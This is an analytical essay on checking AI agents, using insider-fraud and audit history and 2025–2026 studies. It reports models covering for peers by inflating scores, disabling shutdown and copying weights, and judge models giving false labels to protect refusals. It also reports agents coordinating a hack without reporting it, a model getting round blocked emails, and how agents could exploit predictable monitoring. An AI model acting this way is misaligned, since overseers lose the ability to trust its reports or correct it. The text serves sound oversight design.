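Some researchers think that words such as "insider" and "betrayal" lead people to read too much into a machine's output. In 2025 the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that researchers in both fields attributed human traits too readily, relied heavily on striking anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were measuring. A transcript in which a model threatens an executive is one such anecdote, and Lynch and colleagues designed their search methods to produce such transcripts.

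Martin and Mercer accept part of this criticism. They think a model that traded shares on a confidential tip and hid the reason from its manager may not have deceived anyone in the human sense, because management's disapproval had no bearing on the goal it had been given. They defend using human comparisons cautiously as a source of hypotheses, as biologists do when studying animals. That is reasonable as long as somebody tests the hypotheses. Gomez did so with the escalation channel, but nobody has comparable evidence for treating a model's country of origin like an applicant's nationality.

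The analogy can also lead managers to look for the wrong causes. A supervisor who expects a disgruntled employee may watch for resentment, whereas the Claude 4 models appear to have misbehaved because their training had not covered the situation. The remedy was better training material, which is outside the scope of personnel security. A software engineer would add that companies already restrict unreliable programs without considering whether they are loyal.

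The engineer's point is strong, but ordinary software does not usually look for ways around its limits. Mythos 5 invented supporters to influence a maintainer, and Claude Opus 4.5 found a person to carry its message when the system blocked its emails. Engineers who plan only for random faults would be unlikely to anticipate either action, but people who have studied spies and embezzlers might. They can help without settling whether the AI meant to deceive anyone.

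Calling an AI system an insider also raises a difficulty about responsibility. An employee who steals is to blame even if the employer was careless, and the term may suggest that an AI system bears the blame in the same way. That would be convenient for the company that built the system and the company that gave it access. The Pennsylvania court that heard Pollock's case in 1878 held the vault company liable without needing to know who had taken his bonds. Courts could apply similar reasoning to a company whose AI agent empties a customer's account, which would give the company a reason to check the agent regardless of the agent's motives.

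## Who can check an AI system's actions, 2025–2026

A company accountable for its AI agent's conduct needs a way to check the agent. The checker could be another copy of the same model, a model from a different developer, or a person. These options differ in c, the chance that the checker is disloyal if the agent is, and in m, the rate at which an honest checker misses misconduct.

An AI checker counts as disloyal if the aims behind an agent's harmful act also lead the checker to approve it, even if the checker conspired with no one. If the checker approves the act because it fails to recognise the harm, that is a miss. Better information can reduce misses, but a checker that shares the agent's aims may approve the act however much it knows.

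### A copy of the same model

One bank clerk may be honest when another is not, because they have different families, schools and debts. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so if training gave the model an aim that its developers did not intend, every copy has that aim, and c may approach 1.

Some harmful acts have other causes. An attacker may plant instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. A copy that has not read the page is free of the attacker's influence. Let s be the share of harmful acts that come from training, a the chance that a copy passes such an act because of the same training, and b the chance that it sides with the agent when the cause lies elsewhere. Then

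c = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a is 95% and b is 5%. Then c is 86% if training causes 90% of the harmful acts, but 14% if it causes only 10%. A copy could therefore be a decent safeguard against hackers and a very poor one against misalignment. The company could also weaken the protection against hackers by showing the checker everything the agent has read, because that would include the planted instructions. Showing the checker less keeps c down but raises m.

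Many companies use an even weaker arrangement, in which a model reviews its own work in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how this affects the review by showing ten models the same action in different contexts. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other versions, the action appeared as something the model had just done.

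Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous step.

Khullar and colleagues also measured how well the ratings separated working code from broken code. When the model rated code in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working piece got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own code in its next reply, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

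Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself, so its bias toward its own actions seems to depend on where the action appears in the conversation. This is easy to fix, because a company can open a new conversation for each review. The bias was also weaker when another model or a person had produced the action, so developers who test a checker on a fixed set of other people's examples will tend to overestimate how well it checks its own actions. The bias can occur without the model having a hidden aim, and opening a new conversation would not fix a hidden aim.

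### Different models with similar mistakes

Casinos choose people from different departments to count the money. The nearest equivalent for AI is a checker from a different developer, which assumes that different companies' models have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

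When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

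Some of this agreement probably arises because some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too. The agreement is still a problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had some models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too.

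A standard measure shows how much this can weaken a check. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose that two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would be right or wrong together on 82%. If the observed figure is 94%, k is about 0.67, and both models are wrong on 7% of questions. The second model then fails on seven in ten of the questions that the first gets wrong, rather than the one in ten that its 90% accuracy alone would suggest.

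Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and taking each model's confidence into account. They had nine models judge answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also controlled for accuracy, because more accurate models might both deserve higher marks and resemble a good judge, and the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65.

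In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers as correct 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model's answers as correct 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, which had known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Both studies used older models, so their exact percentages may not apply in late 2026, but this trend gives little reason to expect newer models to make more independent mistakes. A stronger objection is that exam questions are not much like an agent's actions. A checker can notice that a payment is larger than the invoice without the knowledge an exam tests. For checks that compare two records, gaps in knowledge that the models share matter less, and a simple program may work as well as a second model.

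### Whether models report or protect each other

Shared mistakes mainly affect m. Researchers in 2026 also studied c by giving models a chance to protect another AI system. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine-learning conference that year, covers eight models from several developers. In one scenario, a model had to score 20 pieces of work by another agent, which would be shut down if the score fell below a threshold, and the work was bad enough to fail. In other scenarios, the model could edit a file that controlled the shutdown, or copy the other agent's weights to a different server.

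All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown or copying the weights. No one had told them to do this; they had only learned about past dealings with the agent. The effect was stronger when the other agent had been cooperative, and rates reached 99% in the most extreme case.

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on the study, warned that "the entire oversight architecture breaks" if a monitor will not report a peer. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) also quotes Peter Wallich, a more sceptical researcher, who thought the sounder conclusion was that models do weird things that people should try to understand better.

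A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, supports part of each view. Five of the models showed the same general pattern, but the size of the effect was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the original, whereas those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The replication also tested a version in which a human employee would lose their job over a low score. Models protected the human about as much as they protected the AI agent.

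That comparison counts against a special loyalty among AI systems. The models look more like the army supervisors who wrote good reviews for Nidal Hasan, or any manager who does not want to end a colleague's career. Ignorance of the rules does not seem to explain their behavior either. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts that showed misconduct, the model wrote in its reasoning that there was a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification.

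Even without knowing the cause, a company can withhold the agent's name and work history from the checker and avoid mentioning what a bad report would lead to.

Lynch and colleagues found that what a judge model is told about the use of its labels can matter a great deal. They gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, such as one to help maintain a system for surveillance of citizens. The judges only had to say whether Sonnet had done what its operator asked, and the correct answer was always no. But they also read that developers would use each "non-compliant" label to train such refusals out of future models.

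| Judge | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |

When Lynch and colleagues reversed the consequence, so that an accurate label would protect the refusals, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 74% to 3%. The judge had evidently been able to tell what happened in the transcripts, so the error is a matter of c more than m.

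The row for Sonnet 4.6 comes closest to directly measuring c for a copy, since that model was judging its own refusals. But 82% is not a sound general estimate, because Lynch and colleagues chose cases that touch on values Claude models tend to defend and did not search as hard for cases that would tempt other companies' models. Many people would also sympathise with a refusal to help with surveillance. The result shows that a copy may protect conduct it approves of, but not whether it would also cover up a theft.

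A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced wrong labels from Mythos Preview to 7%, but the model returned no usable label in 76% of calls, mostly because it declined to give one. An open refusal is much better for the company than a false label, because a person can see the refusal and look at the transcript.

So far, there is little reason to rely on bystander agents to report misconduct by other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of roughly 1,200 agents involved, only a handful considered alerting people and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Nobody had appointed these agents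 as checkers, so the incident is weak evidence of how an appointed checker would behave. But many frauds are discovered through employees' tips, and a company that replaces employees with agents may lose most of those tips.

### People approving an agent's actions

A person has not been through the model's training and usually gains nothing from its misconduct, so c should be low. An agent can still persuade people, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it helped a junior employee post confidential information, so c is not zero, but m is the greater difficulty.

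Agents that write software have often had to ask a person before running each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

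To measure misses, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, so m was about 86%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

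An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts are detailed enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, an improvement of about half a percentage point. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the check's. Presumably the commands the check missed were harder for anyone to recognise, much as some planted medication errors escaped both nurses.

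Anthropic ran this study on its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer who could lose a month's work might read permission requests more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more attentive than usual. Many real users also avoid the requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

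Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work.

The experiment measured the automated check's m but almost nothing about c, because the vendor planted the dangerous commands and no misaligned model had chosen them with the checker in mind. Attacks designed by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, were a somewhat closer test of c. The automated check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. But those attacks were also synthetic, and Anthropic supplies both the agent and the check. The 89% therefore doesn't show that a company worried about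 misalignment can stop using human checkers.

#### Reviewing plans and finished code

People rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people read the plans. It does not show that they would catch 39% of dangerous ones, because a rejection may only mean that the user wanted a different design. Plans arrive less often than commands, and a person can judge a plan without reconstructing the previous hour's work.

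Some companies now put the human check at the end. At Adobe and at Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, agents work without asking about each step, and engineers review the finished code. This gives the reviewer one substantial decision, but the amount of code can grow faster than the number of reviewers. Among business customers, users of the automated check completed about 25% more code changes. With the same number of reviewers, each would have to read more or spend less time on each change. A reviewer of finished code also cannot undo a deletion or leak that happened while the agent was writing it.

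Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automated check for all of his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each comment himself. He seems to reserve his attention for actions that affect other people, which is sensible, but it leaves his own code for the next reviewer to check.

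Human reviewers may get worse at catching errors as agents improve. Martin and Mercer warn that people may trust a system too much if it is right most of the time, and so could miss one very damaging lie. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 500 changes has good reason to expect the next one to be fine, and will probably read it faster.

### How many people would full review take?

Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent takes 100 actions a day, and a person needs five minutes to review an action properly. Reviewing all 100,000 daily actions would take about 8,300 hours, which is the work of about 1,040 people on eight-hour shifts, or slightly more than one person per agent. Few companies would buy agents that needed this much review, and each reviewer would have to make nearly 100 decisions a day, most of them trivial.

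The company could instead review a random 5% of actions, which would take about 52 people. Suppose that they catch 80% of the faults in the actions they see. Each harmful act then has a 4% chance of discovery (5% × 80%), and the chance that an agent escapes after n such acts is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)ⁿ = 0.96ⁿ

An agent that misbehaves 50 times has about a 13% chance of escaping detection, compared with 96% for an agent that commits a single irreversible act.

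The assumed 80% detection rate is generous. If the reviewers caught only 13.6% of faults, as Anthropic's testers did, the agent that misbehaves 50 times would have about a 71% chance of escaping detection. Reviewers of a small sample would probably do better than people busy with their own work, but assuming 80% isn't justified without planting some faults and counting how many the reviewers find.

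The formula also assumes that the agent cannot predict which actions the company will sample. If it can, it may misbehave only in actions that won't be sampled, like the insiders at the Russian institute who knew that the detector was off on Thursdays.

Sampling has one advantage with AI agents that it lacks with employees. If 1,000 agents all run on the same model, a fault found in one is a reason to inspect the records of the rest. A modest sample may be enough to catch small, repeated misconduct, such as padding expense claims. Sampling is nearly useless against a single destructive act, such as deleting the company's backups, by an agent that has behaved perfectly until then.

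### Where people hold the second key

AI developers have adopted a two-person rule for model weights, which are among their most valuable assets. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. As with John Walker's key material, an inventory would not reveal the theft. The stricter security that Anthropic introduced with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included two-party authorisation for access to weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because weights are very large files, the limit gives security staff more time to notice a theft.

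Developers introduced such rules mainly to stop spies and dishonest employees, but the rules also restrict AI agents. Some models in the peer-preservation experiments copied another agent's weights because they had the access to do it alone. A system that requires two people's approval would have stopped them, provided that they could not alter the system or use a person's account. An agent working under an engineer's login could submit an approval that looks like it came from a human.

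Software companies commonly require a second engineer to approve a change before it becomes part of a shared program. If a developer asks an AI agent for a change and then approves the result, the change has had an author and a reviewer, but only one person has looked at it. When GitHub, a service for sharing and reviewing code, introduced its own coding agent in 2025, it did not let the developer who requested a change from the agent also give the required approval. The rule in effect treats the developer and the agent as one party, which is the safer assumption because the agent is acting on that developer's instructions.

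The main question with payments is what exactly the person approves. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a shopper sign a record of the particular goods and price before an agent buys them. If the agent later changes the basket, the approval is no longer valid. Shoppers who will be away at the time of purchase can sign a set of limits in advance, such as a maximum price. This is convenient, but the shopper never sees the actual purchase, so the protection depends on how well the limits are set. Companies can divide supplier invoices the same way, by letting an agent pay small amounts within a limit and asking a second person to release large ones. The screen has to show that person the amount that will leave the bank, which Citibank's screen did not do in 2020.

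All three uses suit a human checker for similar reasons. They are rare enough for a reviewer to take each one seriously. A half-hour delay does little harm, so the reviewer has time to ask questions. And a mistake may be permanent, so checking beforehand is more useful than finding it in an audit a month later.

Suppose that only 20 of the company's 100,000 daily actions are irreversible and important. Two people could spend half an hour on each, which would take 20 hours of work a day, less than the time of three full-time employees. Even if the pair caught only 80% of harmful acts, a single harmful act would have a 20% chance of going undetected, compared with 96% under random sampling by 52 people. Automated checks and a small random sample could cover the remaining 99,980 actions.

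The weak point of this arrangement is choosing the 20 actions. If the agent chooses them, a misaligned agent can leave out the one that most needs checking. Ordinary software should choose them instead, using a rule based on things it can detect, such as the size of a payment, the deletion of a backup or a request to read the weights. Such a list will always be incomplete. For example, an agent might split a large payment into small ones, or give itself broader access in one step and use it in another.

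Anthropic describes a case of the second kind, in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check detected the mismatch. A rule that covered only payments and deletions would have missed it, so any list of actions that need a second person should also include changes to the agent's own permissions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their businesses run on.

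Reviewers also need evidence that the agent did not write. Kerviel satisfied honest checkers for years with his own explanations and forged emails, and an AI agent can produce a plausible summary in seconds. A reviewer can phone the supplier on a number from the company's own records before releasing a payment, and an engineer can open the backup to see whether it works before approving a deletion. These checks take longer than clicking "approve", but a company has time for them if it makes 20 such decisions a day.

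## Outside auditors, from company accounts in 2002 to AI companies in 2026

The people who approve a company's riskiest AI actions usually work for that company, and so do the managers who decide which actions need approval. If those managers want to release a product before a competitor does, they can require approval for fewer actions or overrule the reviewers, and an outside auditor can find out whether they have done so.

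Unlike a second keyholder, who can stop an individual act, an auditor reviews acts after they are over. But the auditor can examine a year of acts together and may notice, for example, that the second keyholder has never refused. How well an audit deters misconduct depends on how likely the audit is to expose it.

Misconduct comes to light only if the auditor sees the relevant records, notices the problem and reports it. Let v be the chance that the auditor sees the records, m the miss rate as before, and c the chance that the auditor keeps quiet to please the company. Then

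chance of exposure = v × (1 − m) × (1 − c)

Suppose v is 80%, m is 20% and c is 75%. The chance of exposure is then 16%. If the auditor never overlooked anything, so that m was zero, the chance would rise only to 20%. Leaving m at 20% and reducing c to 10% would raise it to about 58%. When two large American companies collapsed in 2001 and 2002, Congress concentrated on c, the chance that an auditor keeps quiet.

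### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, also ran partnerships that traded with Enron and helped it keep debts and losses out of its accounts, so he acted for both sides of the deals. The board had waived its conflict-of-interest rules to allow this. Enron's auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting, and a partner who refused to approve the accounts would have put both sets of fees at risk.

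WorldCom, a telephone company, used a simpler method. A $100 million payment to use other companies' lines should have lowered that year's profit by $100 million. WorldCom recorded many such payments as equipment purchases, whose cost is spread over several years. Over ten years, a $100 million purchase lowers each year's profit by only $10 million.

Cynthia Cooper, who ran WorldCom's internal audit department, found the misrecorded entries in the spring of 2002. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the work, but she took it to the board's audit committee. In June WorldCom announced that it had misrecorded $3.8 billion, and the total later grew to about $11 billion. Andersen, an outside firm, had also audited WorldCom. Cooper was an employee of the company she exposed, so an outsider is not necessarily more honest than an employee. She had access to the original entries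 and could report to directors who did not answer to Sullivan.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July. For companies with publicly traded shares, its main rules on auditing were these:

- Independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor, instead of the executives whose accounts the auditor examines.
- The auditor may not also keep the company's books, design its financial software or sell it various other services.
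- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.
- The chief executive and finance chief certify the accounts personally.
- Under section 404, managers assess the company's internal controls every year. At larger companies the auditor must also give an opinion on them.

Section 404 made separation of duties itself subject to audit. An auditor might pick 25 payments and check that in each case one employee approved the payment and another recorded it.

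The Act also created a board to inspect the auditors, funded mainly by a levy on listed companies so that no single company can cut off its funding. From 2015 the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, through current and former board staff, and KPMG staff went back over some of those audits beforehand. Random sampling does not work as a check when the people being inspected know which items were selected. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

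Whether section 404 was worth its cost is still in dispute. In 2010 the economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the size at which the rule first applied. Those above paid much higher audit fees and reported their earnings more cautiously, but on balance the rule reduced the market value of small companies. Companies of such similar size are probably alike in other ways, so this is better evidence than most comparisons of firms with and without a control. But more cautious reporting is only an indirect sign of less fraud.

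Independent directors now choose the auditor, but the company under audit still pays the fee. An accounting firm known for being difficult may still lose clients.

### Rita Crundwell and the city of Dixon

The Act did not cover towns. Rita Crundwell became comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, in 1983 and was in charge of nearly all of its finances. In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name with the initials RSCDA, which made it look like a reserve fund for sewers. Nobody else at the city knew about the account.

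She moved money from the city's funds into its genuine account for capital projects, then wrote cheques from that account to "Treasurer" and paid them into RSCDA. To explain the cheques, she made up invoices from the State of Illinois. She told colleagues that the city was short of money because the state was late with its payments. Over about 21 years she took $53.7 million, including $5.8 million in 2008, and spent much of it on breeding show horses.

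Auditors examined Dixon's accounts every year. The invoices they saw matched Crundwell's books because she had written the invoices herself. Asking the state whether it had sent them would have exposed the fraud. The main auditing firm had also helped to prepare the city's accounts, so it was partly checking its own work. The city sued its auditors and its bank, and in 2013 they settled for $40 million.

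In the autumn of 2011 Crundwell took a long leave, and the city clerk, Kathe Swanson, filled in for her. Swanson asked the bank for statements for all the city's accounts, found one for an account she did not recognise, and took it to the mayor, who called the FBI. Agents arrested Crundwell in April 2012, and a judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison.

Banks have long used compulsory leave to expose concealed transactions. In 1996 the Federal Reserve advised them to keep employees in sensitive posts away from work for at least two consecutive weeks a year, long enough that many concealed transactions would need attention before the employee returned. Kerviel avoided holidays at Société Générale because he had to keep replacing his fictitious trades.

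But Crundwell had often been away at horse shows, and relatives or colleagues had collected the city's post for her. Her absence put her at risk only when her substitute got complete records directly from the bank. Leave does little if the person returns to untouched work, or if substitutes see only what the absent employee has chosen to leave for them. In the formula above, v had been close to zero for the secret account, and the auditors' honesty and skill could not make up for that unless they asked someone other than Crundwell.

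### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to choose and pay an approved auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the state's pollution control board, which could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

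Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change this for some plants. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a new system for two years. The rest kept the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
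- A common fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

The engineers also measured pollution at plants under the old system so the researchers could check how truthful ordinary audits were. Ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys), while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly.

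Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Many auditors worked under both systems in the same period, and they reported more truthfully when the common fund paid them. This is perhaps the most useful result, because it means the reform worked mainly by changing who could dismiss auditors and whether anybody would repeat their measurements, rather than by finding more honest auditors.

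The plants also polluted less under the new system. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Those plants presumably expected the board to punish them once it had accurate reports.

Because the experiment introduced the changes together, it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the common fund or the repeat measurements. It also relied on a regulator that could impose severe penalties. In a later experiment, the same four economists roughly doubled the rate of inspections at a random half of 960 Gujarat plants, and average pollution hardly changed. The extra inspections mostly turned up violations too mild for the board to punish. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

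### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In 2026, AI companies began to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced such access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic added that the evaluators should not hold shares in the company.

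Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the removed information.

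Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Both give outsiders desks and daily access, but bank examiners work for the government. The law entitles them to see the bank's records, the bank cannot make them leave, and their agency can order changes. METR has none of these powers, though it publishes its findings, while examiners' findings are normally confidential. Legal power also does not guarantee that problems get fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023.

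#### The redacted report of November 2026

METR's first long assessment with close access measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

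METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public report. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This was much broader than the categories it announced in October, perhaps because work on the report had begun two months earlier. Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help competitors develop AI faster. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

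On 27 November, a British House of Commons committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the company's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. In a reply with the same title, sent the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

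Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a technique that makes AI research faster could speed up every competitor, including careless ones. But that is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, and the committee was offering to keep it confidential. The data could still leak, and members of parliament may not be able to judge it themselves, but a second group of evaluators could do so without any of it becoming public. The engineers in Gujarat did much the same when they repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements, and the auditors reported more truthfully under a system in which they knew their work might be checked this way.

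Each outside evaluator given access to a company's secrets is another party that could leak them or have them stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A company therefore has some reason to ask about an evaluator's security before sharing secrets with it.

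### Whether METR is independent enough

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it lacks independence, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. He was writing in September, before Anthropic had published its terms. On independence, he could quote METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. In his view, the law would not let an accountant with comparably close ties to a company audit it.

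Friendships are a concern, since Nidal Hasan's supervisors wrote him good reviews without being bribed. But METR does not depend on Anthropic for income the way Andersen depended on Enron. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no compensation for this work, although companies provide access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026. Access is still very valuable to a research group, and an evaluator who fears losing it may soften a finding without being paid to.

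METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on AI doing AI research in one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions were poor. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These reviews are evidence that c is well below 100%, but they are weaker evidence about a finding that would block an Anthropic product launch, because so far METR has agreed that the risks were low.

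Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement. Doing so would be embarrassing, and METR could make it public, but embarrassment may not deter Anthropic much when a competitor is about to release a better model.

One of Anthropic's other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, raises the older problem of auditors who sell other services. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. A damaging evaluation of Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. The 2002 rules would not apply here, but they exist because of conflicts like this. Anthropic acknowledged that there were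 no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), it announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

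Four organisations are less likely than one to share friends, funders and blind spots. But a narrow scope lowers v, since a problem may lie between two assessors' areas. A delay also matters more than it does for company accounts, because a newer model may have replaced the one assessed if the report appears three months late.

Earlier work at OpenAI shows that close access can help outsiders find weaknesses. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. When they started, the system did not cover reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI wrote that month, in "How we detect frontier model misalignment", that it now monitors all such training for its most capable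 models. Attacking the monitoring system gave OpenAI specific problems to fix, which an opinion on its general level of safety would not have done.

The table compares these arrangements with the older ones.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed American company since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | The directors, but the law requires a new auditor | The auditor's opinion is public |
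| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A common fund | Neither plant nor auditor | The regulator |
| Resident bank examiner | A government agency | The agency, often from fees on banks | The agency | The agency and the bank |
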